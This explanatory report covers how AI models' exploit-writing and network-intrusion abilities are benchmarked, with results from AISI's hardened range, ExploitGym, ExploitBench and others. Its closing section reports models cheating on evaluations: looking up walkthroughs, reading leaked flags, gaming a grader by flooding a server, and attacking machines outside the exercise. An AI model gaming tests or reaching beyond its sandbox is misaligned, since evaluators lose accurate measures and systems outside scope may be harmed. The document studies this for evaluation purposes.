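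The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own Windows system for controlling accounts and permissions. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists some of the protections:

- a single sign-on system for users
- a dedicated workstation for the most powerful administrator accounts
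- signing or encryption of internal traffic
- software on the machines that automatically looks for malicious activity

SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The whole job took five months.

The agent started on a machine connected to the network but had no network account. It had to obtain a scrambled copy of the password of the research section's main administrator, which would show it had gained control of that section. AISI gave it no guidance beyond this objective.

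GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Twelve successes in 12 runs would be surprising if a model's true success rate were much below three quarters, though the rate could still be less than 100%. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

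How the models won matters as much as the numbers. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools when existing ones didn't work. They drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. A model that follows a planted path may only be recognising a pattern from its training data. That explanation is much less plausible when the designers didn't know of a path.

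It also makes the result less harmless. Zero Energy's company is fictional, but its Windows systems are real, and a new technique that works on them might work in a real company with a similar set-up. An invented target this realistic offers only part of the protection of a toy photo viewer. The range still keeps the attack away from real data as long as its isolation holds, but at least one range test by another organisation has reached real people.

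### Too small, too tidy, undefended?

Security professionals have long objected that artificial targets are much easier than real ones. In spring 2026 that was a good reason to be cautious about AISI's results, as the institute itself said. Zero Energy answers part of the objection. Its network had serious protections, expert reviewers and no intended route in, and two models broke into it anyway. It is no longer reasonable to assume that models succeed on ranges only because the designers built in a route.

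In this case, though, a mistake in the settings of the range's router let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines. The models therefore started from a better position than AISI had intended, and the result doesn't show that they could have got through the outer layer. But the mistake remained even though a specialist company and a national security agency had both worked on the design. Real networks have plenty of similar mistakes, so a model that notices and uses one has shown a skill that matters outside the test.

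The criticism that ranges are too small and tidy is harder to assess, because tidiness can help either the attacker or the defender. Zero Energy has no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old machines that accumulate in a real organisation. A larger network gives an intruder more to search and more chances to get lost, but it also contains more weak points, including people who can be tricked into giving up a password. AISI notes that a network without cloud services is unusual today, so success there may not carry over directly to most companies, but this doesn't mean that most companies are safer.

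The lack of defenders is a more serious gap. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to investigate an alarm and remove the intruder. A typical run took 15 hours, so an alert team would have had time to do so. These models also seem relatively weak at staying hidden. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent on Irregular's tests of evading detection, though it got everything right in the other two groups of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 percent on the evasion tests. RAND argues that tests should now include active defenders, and AISI had already announced in the spring that it was working on this.

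AISI had also switched off some Windows protections because they didn't work well on simulated machines. One was Credential Guard, which makes stored login details harder to steal. The systems lacked updates from September 2026 onward, so any flaws those updates fixed were still open. Both choices made the attack easier by an unknown amount. Other conditions made it harder than it might be for a determined attacker, who could use better software around the model, spend more than a few hundred dollars, or have an expert direct it. AISI did not measure how much the models could help such an attacker.

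These limits affect how strongly the result supports OpenAI's own rating. OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity when it launched the model in November 2026, and AISI says its results support the view that both Astra models meet that threshold. The results fit the part of the definition about devising new attacks from a broad goal, but they are weaker evidence for the part about zero-day exploits for hardened, real systems because the target company was simulated.

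"Hardened" can also mean different things. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The same model beat AISI's hardened network in every run it finished. The two testers presumably used different standards, so a claim that a model can or can't defeat hardened systems means little unless the tester lists the protections that were running.

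None of this isolates the skill of writing exploits. A model passes Zero Energy by stealing one password, which it could do with new exploits, by misusing legitimate features or by taking advantage of a mistake in the router's settings. GPT-5.6 Sol never passed, though it had averaged 85 percent on Irregular's tasks in finding and exploiting flaws. It may still be able to write a dangerous exploit for a single program.

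## How is exploit-writing tested on real flaws that have been patched?

An evaluator can measure exploit-writing on its own by giving a model a real program with one known flaw and asking it to exploit that flaw. The program is as large and untidy as the software people use every day, and nobody planted the flaw. Most published tests of this kind use flaws that the software's makers have already fixed.

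In the photo viewer example, suppose the maker adds the missing size check in version 2. The evaluator installs version 1 on an isolated computer, gives the model the picture that crashes the viewer, and asks for a picture that runs a program instead. If the finished picture leaks, it can't harm anyone who has installed version 2.

With a patched flaw, the vulnerable version, the repaired version and often an input that triggers the flaw are public. Unlike in a search for zero-days, every model can therefore attempt the same task, and another team can repeat the test later.

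A model may have read about a patched flaw, or even an exploit for it, during training. Evaluators can reduce this problem by choosing flaws with no published exploit, or flaws that became public after the model's training data ends.

### The ExploitGym task

Wang, Schiller and colleagues published ExploitGym, the broadest of these tests, in May 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now report scores on it. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), the University of California, Berkeley, directed the research. Cheng and colleagues add that security researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three companies whose models ExploitGym tests, contributed to it.

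The original version has 898 tasks in three domains. The largest is ordinary open-source programs, mainly from the OSS-Fuzz collection that CyberGym also used. The second is V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The third, with 193 tasks, is the kernel at the core of the Linux operating system.

Each task gives the agent an input that already triggers the flaw, which is the point where CyberGym's tasks end. The agent also receives a description of the flaw, the vulnerable source code, its build scripts and a compiled copy to experiment on. Another copy runs on a separate target, which holds a flag that the agent has no permission to read. To reach the flag, the agent has to make the target run unauthorised code with privileges that the target's security should have denied.

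The agent gets no finished exploit and no specialised tools for analysing flaws. It can download standard software packages, but a filter blocks most of the internet, partly to stop the agent from searching for an answer. ExploitGym also generates a new flag instead of using a fixed string, so a model can't have memorised it.

The team had to stop the agent from reading the flag without an exploit. It left out open-source programs that exist to run scripts, because a script that can already open files could read the flag. It also removed commands from V8's testing shell that would have read the file directly. The team rebuilt the ordinary programs without the sanitizers that CyberGym relies on, because an exploit needs the program to keep running after the first memory error.

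Entries to kernelCTF, a Google programme that rewards people for exploiting the Linux kernel, come with complete exploits, so the team cut each one down to an input that only triggers the flaw and removed the exploitation details from the description. Some flaws in ordinary programs had no public trigger input, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the missing inputs and the researchers checked them by hand.

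An agent that captures the flag passes only if a judge, itself an AI agent, decides that the exploit used the intended flaw. The judge reads the record of the run and the exploit files. The check matters because old software usually has several flaws, and the agent may have got in through a different one.

### What the models achieved

In the main experiment, each model had one attempt of up to two hours at every task, with mitigations and safeguards disabled. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, and the judge accepted 157 of them as successes, or 17.5 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags and had 120 successes, or 13.4 percent. GPT-5.4 had 54 successes, and none of the other four models had more than 15.

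Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 on successes but only slightly ahead on flags. GPT-5.5 exploited a flaw other than the assigned one 90 times, and Mythos Preview did so 69 times. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw close to the assigned one. Less often, it decided the assigned flaw was impossible to exploit and looked for new ones elsewhere in the program.

The team ranks models by successes because this keeps the comparison controlled and matches what a defender often needs to know, which is how serious a particular flaw is. But an attacker can use any flaw that works, so the flag count is arguably the better measure of danger. By that count, Mythos Preview broke into a quarter of the targets. Some of the extra break-ins may be less impressive than they look, because the targets are old versions of programs and an agent's training data may describe other flaws that people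 have since found in them.

The models differed most on kernel tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 22 and Mythos Preview on 12, while no other model managed more than one. Kernel memory is hard to predict because every running process shares it. Many kernel flaws also depend on timing that an attacker can't fully control, and a crash leaves few clues about its cause. The overall score doesn't reflect GPT-5.5's lead on these tasks, even though a kernel exploit can give an attacker control of the whole machine.

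The two leading models also solved different sets of targets, with only 91 in common. Across all the experiments, including some longer runs, at least one model exploited the intended flaw in 239 targets. Someone with access to several models could therefore exploit considerably more targets than the best single score suggests.

Nobody knows the highest achievable score, because the team doesn't have a working exploit for every task and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. If some are, a model that succeeds on 17.5 percent of the tasks has succeeded on a larger, unknown share of the possible ones.

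### With the defences switched on

The team then turned on standard mitigations, such as random memory layouts and V8's internal sandbox, and reran the tasks that each model had solved.

| Domain | Mythos Preview, mitigations off | Mythos Preview, mitigations on | GPT-5.5, mitigations off | GPT-5.5, mitigations on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
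| Linux kernel | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 of its 157 tasks, or 29 percent, GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120, GPT-5.4 on 3 of its 54, and the remaining models on none. The mitigations evidently work, but the best models sometimes get past them. Mythos Preview did especially well on V8, where it kept nearly half its successes.

Mitigations may not account for all of the 71 percent drop in Mythos Preview's successes, because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The team would have needed to repeat the tasks with mitigations off to measure how much of the drop was due to chance. The second round also left out every task that a model had failed the first time, though the model might have solved some of those on another attempt, even with mitigations on. The 45 successes are therefore best read as a minimum, equal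 to 5 percent of the full set.

Breaking into a well-maintained computer takes more than beating these mitigations. The V8 tasks run the engine in a bare testing shell, not in a complete browser. For many of the ordinary programs, a small piece of test code feeds input straight to the vulnerable part, whereas an attacker would have to get the input there through the finished application.

### Time limits, refusals and filters

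Two hours was too short for the strongest models. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36 percent of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 24 percent. The team gave Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 up to six hours per task, but doing the same for the other models would have cost too much. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes in the first half hour and then made almost no progress. Mythos Preview kept solving tasks well past two hours, with no clear sign of levelling off. A short test would therefore have underestimated Mythos Preview but not Opus 4.6.

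Some attempts failed because the model refused the task or gave up early, not because it lacked skill. The team used OpenAI and Anthropic programmes that turn off filters for approved security researchers, but this doesn't undo any refusals a model learned in training. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks, and GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, refused 23. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early after deciding that the flaw wasn't exploitable, which probably helps explain why Opus 4.7 succeeded 7 times while the older Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times.

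The team also ran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's normal filters on. In 88.2 percent of cases, the filters blocked it before it used any tools. In the rest, it made a few requests and explored the target but made no progress towards an exploit. This is good evidence that the filters stop someone who openly asks for an exploit. It is only weak evidence that they would stop an attacker who disguises the request or splits it into harmless-looking parts, because the researchers used their ordinary instructions.

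Cheng and colleagues write that every model received identical prompts, but the ExploitGym team reports giving Mythos Preview an extra file of instructions. Neither account includes a measurement of the file's effect. The file may explain part of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5, but a page of advice probably doesn't account for the difference between Mythos Preview's 157 successes and Opus 4.6's 15.

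### Checking the judges

A program can check whether a run captured the flag, but deciding whether the exploit used the intended flaw takes judgment. To test whether AI judges could make that decision reliably, two of the researchers separately reviewed 59 runs that had captured the flag. Both were unsure about one run, which they dropped. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the researchers on all of the remaining 58. A judge based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and wrongly accepted two exploits that had used an unrelated flaw.

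For most models, both judges scored every run that captured a flag. They agreed on 294 of 313 runs, and people settled the rest. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 experiments itself, and only the Claude judge scored them.

That gave Mythos Preview the more lenient judge, but the advantage was probably small. In the expert check, the Claude judge wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 exploits that had used an unrelated flaw. At that rate, it would have wrongly accepted about five of Mythos Preview's exploits, leaving about 152 successes instead of 157. The error rate would have to be roughly five times higher for Mythos Preview's total to fall to GPT-5.5's.

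More recent scores depend on judges that this check didn't cover. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 and its predecessors, each model judged its own exploits. A lenient model could raise its success count, but only by counting one kind of break-in as another, because it would still need the flag. Publishing the flag count next to the success count would show outsiders the most that such leniency could add.

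### Scores since May

ExploitGym has shrunk slightly since its release. The version in Anthropic's September system card has 869 tasks: 502 on ordinary programs, 181 on V8 and 186 on the Linux kernel. Scores have risen quickly over the same period.

| Model | Tasks solved | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% | November |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 30.4% | September |
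| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | September |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 28.4% | September |
| MopMonk-DS-1.0-Preview | 24.3% | November |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | September |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 17.5% | May |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.4% | May |

The September figures come from OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The top score belongs to GPT-6 Cyber, a cybersecurity model that OpenAI launched two months later, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026). Abdullahi's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricts the model to authorised security researchers.

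The best score has nearly tripled in six months, but the test conditions also changed. The May tests had a two-hour limit, while OpenAI tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol with no time limit. OpenAI says both work fast enough that a six-hour limit would have made little difference. The rise from Sol to Astra is the safest comparison in the table because the same company tested both under the same time rule. Mythos 5.1 and Sol are effectively tied, and small differences in how each company runs the test could easily reverse their order.

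OpenAI's table gives only one score per model, with no separate score for runs with mitigations on. It is therefore unclear whether the newer models have also become better at beating defences, which matters more for real attacks than a higher score against undefended programs.

MopMonk is a Chinese security model that a specialist team trained from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and released on 27 November. 机器之心's *国产安全大模型的最强扫地僧！跨越从发现到利用漏洞的天堑* (2026) reports that it solved 211 tasks, almost 60 percent more than the original model, and ranked in the top seven. The article is promotional, but its figures are consistent with the 869-task version. If the result holds up, a team outside the leading laboratories has passed the score that Mythos Preview recorded in May, when Anthropic considered that model too dangerous for general release. Part of the gain came from extra training, so testing a model once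 before release doesn't show what it could do after others modify it.

ExploitGym requires the model to exploit one particular flaw, which keeps scores down. Anthropic's Firefox test gives the model more choice, using flaws in version 147 of the browser that were fixed in version 148. The model receives 50 groups of crashes, is told to start from one, and has to work out which crashes would give it a usable exploit primitive. Mythos 5.1 wrote a full exploit in 245 of 250 attempts and Opus 5 in 131. The comparison with ExploitGym is rough, because the targets differ and the Firefox test leaves out the browser's process sandbox and several other defences. A model could also do well by repeatedly exploiting one or two good flaws. But a real attacker with many known crashes could do the same, so ExploitGym may understate what a model can do for someone who needs only one of them to work.

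### Flaws in websites

ExploitGym doesn't cover Windows, iOS, Android, or the web applications behind online shops and company portals. Web applications usually have different kinds of flaws, such as accepting form input without checking it.

CVE-Bench, which Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether AI agents can exploit 40 critical flaws from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue that assigns a number to each known flaw. Each flaw is in a working copy of the affected web application. An agent passes if it causes any of eight kinds of harm, such as reading private files, changing the database, logging in as an administrator or taking the site offline. The agent receives a description of the flaw in one version of the test but has to find a way to attack the application by itself in the other.

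One advantage of checking for harm instead of a captured flag is that the eight outcomes resemble what a victim would suffer. Another is that it credits attacks that never run unauthorised code, which would count as failures in ExploitGym. The best agents exploited up to 13 percent of the flaws, or only about five of the 40. The models behind those agents are now far out of date, so the result is useful mainly as a record of how weak agents were at this in early 2025.

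*BountyBench*, by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, appeared the same year and separates exploiting a flaw from finding it. It uses 40 flaws for which organisations had paid the people who reported them, and sets three tasks on each: detect the flaw, exploit it, or patch it. The best agent exploited 67.5 percent of the flaws when told what they were, but no agent detected more than about one in eight. Those agents therefore struggled mostly with knowing where to look. ExploitGym also tells the agent where to look, so its scores are a better measure of an attacker who works from public advisories than of one who has to discover new flaws.

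### Simulated theft

SCONE-bench, short for Smart Contract Exploitation benchmark, measures exploits in dollars. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds cryptocurrency and pays it out according to fixed rules. If the rules contain a mistake, an attacker may be able to take the money, and thieves have often done so. Anthropic and its fellowship programme built the benchmark with MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

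The model works on a local simulation of a contract that somebody has already exploited, so no real money moves. It has to find the flaw, which the evaluators don't point out, and write an exploit that takes as much of the contract's money as possible. The evaluators convert the takings to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real attack and add up the totals.

In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported results on 12 contracts. All 12 real exploits came to light after 1 January 2026, later than any tested model's training data, so no model could have memorised the answers. Each model had eight attempts per contract, and only its best one counted. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took a simulated $35 million, while the next-best model took about $20 million. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit one of the contracts, and only it and Claude Opus 4.7 exploited another.

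People without security expertise can understand a score in dollars. Such a score also gives a model credit for extracting more money from the same flaw, which a pass/fail score would miss. But the total depends heavily on how much money each contract held, so a model that exploits one rich contract can outscore a model that exploits several poor ones, even if the flaw in the rich contract was easier to exploit.

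This makes the growth figures hard to interpret. Cheng and colleagues calculate that the amount taken by Anthropic's models since Claude Opus 4.5 has doubled every 0.7 months, compared with every 1.1 months for earlier models. With only 12 contracts in the set, one additional success can raise the total sharply. Mythos Preview's success rate of 12 out of 12 is a more reliable finding, but it also means that a better model could raise the total only by extracting more from contracts that Mythos Preview has already exploited.

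### What a patch makes safe, and what it doesn't

Every flaw in ExploitGym had been fixed in the affected project's own code before the team included it. But V8 is also part of Microsoft's Edge browser, parts of Android, and desktop applications such as Slack and Discord. Each product's maker has to adopt a V8 fix and release an update, and then somebody has to install it. An exploit for a patched V8 flaw can therefore keep working against one product after it has stopped working against another.

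The test's simplified conditions provide some protection. An exploit that works only with mitigations off would fail against most computers in ordinary use, and an exploit for one build of the Linux kernel may also need substantial changes before it works on another. A skilled attacker could make those changes, and would have a head start over someone starting from only a crash. The exploits that beat the mitigations, 45 from Mythos Preview and 21 from GPT-5.5, would be the easiest to adapt, so they need the most careful handling.

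Patching a flaw also doesn't block a new way of bypassing a mitigation, which could work with other flaws, just as a method developed on an invented target could. Agents also still find other flaws, as they did in CyberGym. Some of the 159 flags that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 captured through unintended flaws may have involved zero-days, and the ExploitGym team committed to coordinated disclosure of any it found.

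To avoid memorised answers, evaluators have to use newer flaws, which fewer people have patched. OpenAI therefore tested GPT-6 Astra on V8 flaws from the previous three months. Astra found and used two zero-days during the test, which OpenAI said it was disclosing to the software's maintainers.

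## What does partial credit on the way to an exploit show?

ExploitGym scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, so an agent that makes no progress on a flaw gets the same result as one that stops a step short of taking over the program. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) splits exploit-writing into 16 capabilities and checks each one separately to record how far an agent gets. It uses 41 patched flaws in Chrome's V8 engine.

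The agent gets the vulnerable source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, but no trigger input. All of V8's standard mitigations are on, including its internal sandbox, which separates the memory a web page can use from the rest of the program. In the main ExploitGym experiment, by contrast, agents started with a trigger input and faced no mitigations.

### Five tiers

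| Tier | What the agent has shown it can do | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Make V8 run the flawed code | 2 |
| 4 | Trigger the flaw | 3 |
| 3 | Build exploit primitives that work inside the sandbox | 4 |
| 2 | Locate, read or change memory outside the sandbox | 5 |
| 1 | Redirect the program, or run code of its own | 2 |

In the photo viewer example, the picture that crashes the viewer is in tier 4, and the one that runs a program of the attacker's choice is in tier 1.

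A program does all the scoring, with no human or AI judge. To check whether the agent has triggered the flaw, the program runs the agent's file on versions of V8 from before and after the patch and compares the results. To check primitives, it sets a challenge, such as reading back a random number from memory the file should not be able to reach. It repeats the challenge three times, with new numbers and a different memory layout, and gives credit only if the file passes every time. A memorised answer fails because the right answer keeps changing. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory address, and none earned credit. A model can still apply a technique it has read about to a new case, as a human expert would.

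The agent can submit any number of files and keeps credit for every capability it has shown. If it runs its own code, the attempt ends with the full 16 points, even if the program never checked some of the lower capabilities.

### Where the models stopped

Lee and Brumley gave each of nine models three runs per flaw, with up to 300 turns per run. A turn is one round of thinking plus an action, such as running a command. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage in at least one run.

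| Model | Triggered the flaw | Primitives inside the sandbox | Capabilities outside the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
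| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every model triggered some flaws, though the two weakest triggered only five or six. Most of the others also built primitives inside the sandbox, but only Mythos Preview regularly escaped it.

In a second set of runs, the harness sent the models automatic coaching messages, such as telling an agent that had stopped early to keep going. Mythos Preview ran its own code by exploiting 16 flaws in these runs. Cheng and colleagues combine both sets and report 21 of 41, counting any flaw that the model fully exploited at least once in six runs. GPT-5.5 ran its own code only when using OpenAI's Codex software. Lee and Brumley count one such success, and Cheng and colleagues count two.

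It's unclear how independent the Mythos Preview result is. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied credits for using its models but had no part in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that the company ran all the Claude trials and that the benchmark's creators then verified the results.

### Equal averages, unequal danger

The public leaderboard also ranks models by mean capability, which Epoch AI describes as the average share of the 16 capabilities that a model shows per run. This average can hide the difference between a model that writes exploits and one that doesn't.

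Suppose two models each attempt four flaws. Model A runs its own code on two of them, for 16 points each, and only reaches the flawed code on the other two, for 2 points each. Its total is 36, an average of 9. Model B reaches and triggers all four flaws and builds every primitive inside the sandbox, but never gets out. That earns 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 points per flaw, so its average is also 9, even though it has written no working exploits and Model A has written two.

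A model could average 15 out of 16 without finishing an exploit, because running its own code adds only one point to a run that has earned the other 15. GPT-5.5 came close to this on one flaw, where it demonstrated every capability except running its own code.

According to the technology news site The Decoder, Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 without coaching and 9.90 with it. With coaching, it got outside the sandbox on 27 flaws, up from 21, but fully exploited 16, down from 18. The average can rise while the number of exploited flaws falls because the average covers every run, whereas a flaw counts as exploited if one run in three succeeds. The drop of two flaws could also be chance.

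By September, OpenAI was reporting 100 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 78.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70 percent for Claude Opus 5. A model can score 100 percent only by using each of the 41 flaws to run its own code, but a score of 78.5 percent could come from many different combinations of finished exploits and near misses.

The benchmark can't measure any improvement beyond Astra, which scored 100 percent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also raises the concern that the model's training data may have included some of these old flaws. On the company's newer test, which uses 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, Astra scored 39.0 percent and Sol 5.5 percent. That test requires the model to run its own code in V8 and in official Chrome releases, which some of the flaws may not allow. The drop from 100 to 39 percent therefore doesn't show how much Astra relied on memory.

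### Testing Kimi K3

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used ExploitBench to assess Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July, which would let anyone download and modify it. The joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), came out on 23 July.

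| | ExploitBench score | Flaws on which the model ran its own code |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US models (average) | 76.2% | 20 of 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 of 41 |

Kimi K3 wrote no exploits, but the assessment's chart labels these scores a "success rate", which could lead a reader to think it had written them for a third of the flaws. A score of 32 percent is about five capabilities per flaw, which a model would earn by reaching and triggering every flaw and going no further. The two institutes also published tier-by-tier counts, which are much more useful here than the headline score.

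Kimi K3 did better at attacking a network. It finished The Last Ones, the UK institute's simulated company network, in one of ten attempts, and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. A model that couldn't complete a single V8 exploit could still sometimes take over a weakly defended network, so a zero in ExploitBench's top tier doesn't guarantee that a model is harmless.

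The institutes called the assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited them to a few tests, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability came from ExploitBench alone. They also tested the US models with safeguards disabled, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits. The comparison is therefore about underlying ability and doesn't show which model would be more useful to an attacker who has only the public versions.

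Other open models have since written complete browser exploits. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June, scored 24.4 percent, below Kimi K3. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM 5.3, built working exploits for six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users.

### Do the lower tiers predict the top one?

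Reaching the flawed code predicts almost nothing about whether a model can write an exploit, because every model reached it on at least 38 of the 41 flaws. The patch shows the agent which lines to reach, and many patches come with a test that helps the agent reach them.

Triggering the flaw isn't a much better guide. In the coached runs, GPT-5.5 triggered 32 flaws and Mythos Preview triggered 38, which would look like a small difference on a benchmark that measured only triggering. GPT-5.5 ran its own code on none of them, and Mythos Preview did so on 16.

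Counting primitives built inside the sandbox can also rank models wrongly. Without coaching, Gemini 3.1 Pro built them for more flaws than GPT-5.5 did, but only GPT-5.5 got outside the sandbox. Coaching raised GPT-5.5's count inside the sandbox from 13 to 22, while its count outside fell from two to one.

Getting outside the sandbox is the best warning sign of the four. Mythos Preview finished the exploit on 18 of the 21 flaws where it got that far. But other models may be much less likely to finish. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, tested two open models on the 21 flaws that Mythos Preview had fully exploited. In their most successful set-up, MiMo-V2.6-Pro could read memory outside the sandbox on 11 flaws and ran its own code on 5. A version of DeepSeek V4 Flash could read memory outside the sandbox on 7 and ran its own code on 2.

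A model that fails at a lower tier may still succeed at a higher one. Some flaws in V8's compiler rarely cause a crash, because they make V8 produce wrong instructions without an immediate memory error. In one successful run, Mythos Preview built primitives inside the sandbox before it produced a crash that earned credit.

People can also misjudge how much an attacker can do with a flaw. Lee and another exploit writer had discussed one line of attack and dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview came up with the same approach and made it work.

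Whether a model's stopping point marks the limit of its ability is more disputed. Lee and Brumley think the public models lacked the necessary reasoning, because many runs stalled with turns to spare. They add that each step up the ladder took roughly ten times as many turns as the one before, so a larger budget would help little. But their own figures don't support the tenfold estimate, since in its successful runs Mythos Preview typically had its first primitives by about turn 40 and was running its own code between turns 110 and 200.

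Kang and colleagues show that a run that ends with turns left may have ended too soon. Under the original rules, a run ended when the agent stopped taking actions, which happened in more than 90 percent of their runs. Neither open model ran its own code on any of the 21 flaws under those rules. The team then made the agents continue for up to 2,000 turns and changed how the harness handled their notes, which led to the five full exploits by MiMo and the two by DeepSeek. MiMo's score, which combines the capabilities from three runs on each flaw, rose from 32.4 to 67.0 percent.

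Lee and Brumley's experiment didn't include GPT-5.5 or Gemini, and its 21 flaws were ones that an AI model had already shown it could exploit, so the result doesn't prove that either model would have gone further. OpenAI did find a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 5.5 percent on the newer V8 flaws with a 300-turn limit and 11.5 percent with fewer limits. Kimi K3 might also have done better in longer runs. A model that scores zero in the top tier but does well in the tiers below is worth testing for longer.

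### The benchmark still asks for complete exploits

Partial credit doesn't by itself make the test safer. ExploitBench sets complete exploits as the goal and instructs the agent not to give up and to keep working towards higher capabilities. The scoring adds detail about runs that fall short, but it doesn't stop a capable model from finishing an exploit. Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 21 flaws with V8's sandbox switched on, and Astra's perfect score implies exploits for all 41.

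All the flaws have patches, which limits the danger. Cheng and colleagues compare a complete success to taking control of one browser tab, and an attacker would have to get past further defences to control the whole computer. But these exploits already bypass mitigations that most of the ExploitGym experiments left off, and even an unfinished run may leave behind primitives that would save a skilled attacker much of the work.

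A scoring program can also help train AI models to write better exploits. Lee and Brumley recommend theirs for this purpose because it gives consistent results and needs no AI judge. They have published the benchmark's code and test environments.

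## How do cheating, leaked answers and test conditions distort the scores?

A score on an exploit test is useful only if the model succeeded by exploiting flaws and failed only where it lacked the skill, and a single percentage doesn't show whether that happened. Models sometimes reach the answer by a shortcut, which makes scores too high. Evaluators often give them too little time or poor tools, which makes scores too low.

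### Cheating

CAISI searched the records of tests it had already run to find out how often models cheat. Hamin and Edelman, who reported the results for the institute in late 2025, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what the evaluators wanted to measure and the test they built. A model doesn't have to break a rule or know it is doing anything wrong to cheat in this sense.

Cheating can be divided into solution contamination and grader gaming. In solution contamination, the model finds information that gives away the answer. CAISI found examples in its runs of Cybench. Competitors often post walkthroughs after a competition, and in one run GPT-5 used its command line to find a walkthrough online, pick out the flag and submit it. GPT-5 succeeded three times by looking up answers, and OpenAI's older o3 did so once. Agents also found a Cybench flag in a configuration file that CAISI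 had accidentally left within their reach, so cutting off the internet doesn't stop every leak.

In grader gaming, the model satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task. One CVE-Bench task required GPT-4o to make a server hang by exploiting a particular flaw. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, and the scoring program recorded a success because it checked only whether the server was down. Flooding a server takes no skill at writing exploits, though a real attacker might be happy with the outcome.

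Successful cheating was fairly rare, accounting for at least 0.3 percent of all attempts on Cybench and 4.8 percent on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. The second figure is still serious because success rates on CVE-Bench were low to begin with. If a score of 13 percent, the best in the original experiments, included five percentage points of cheating, more than a third of it would be false. Much of the CVE-Bench cheating occurred in a few of the 15 tasks, where several models had found the same loopholes. The benchmark's makers have since closed some loopholes, and *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that agents' success rates fell as a result.

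Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, for example, and no guess was right. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which tried to cheat in its cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. These figures look worse than CAISI's partly because they count attempts. They include attacks on machines outside the exercise, whether or not the attack helped the model's score.

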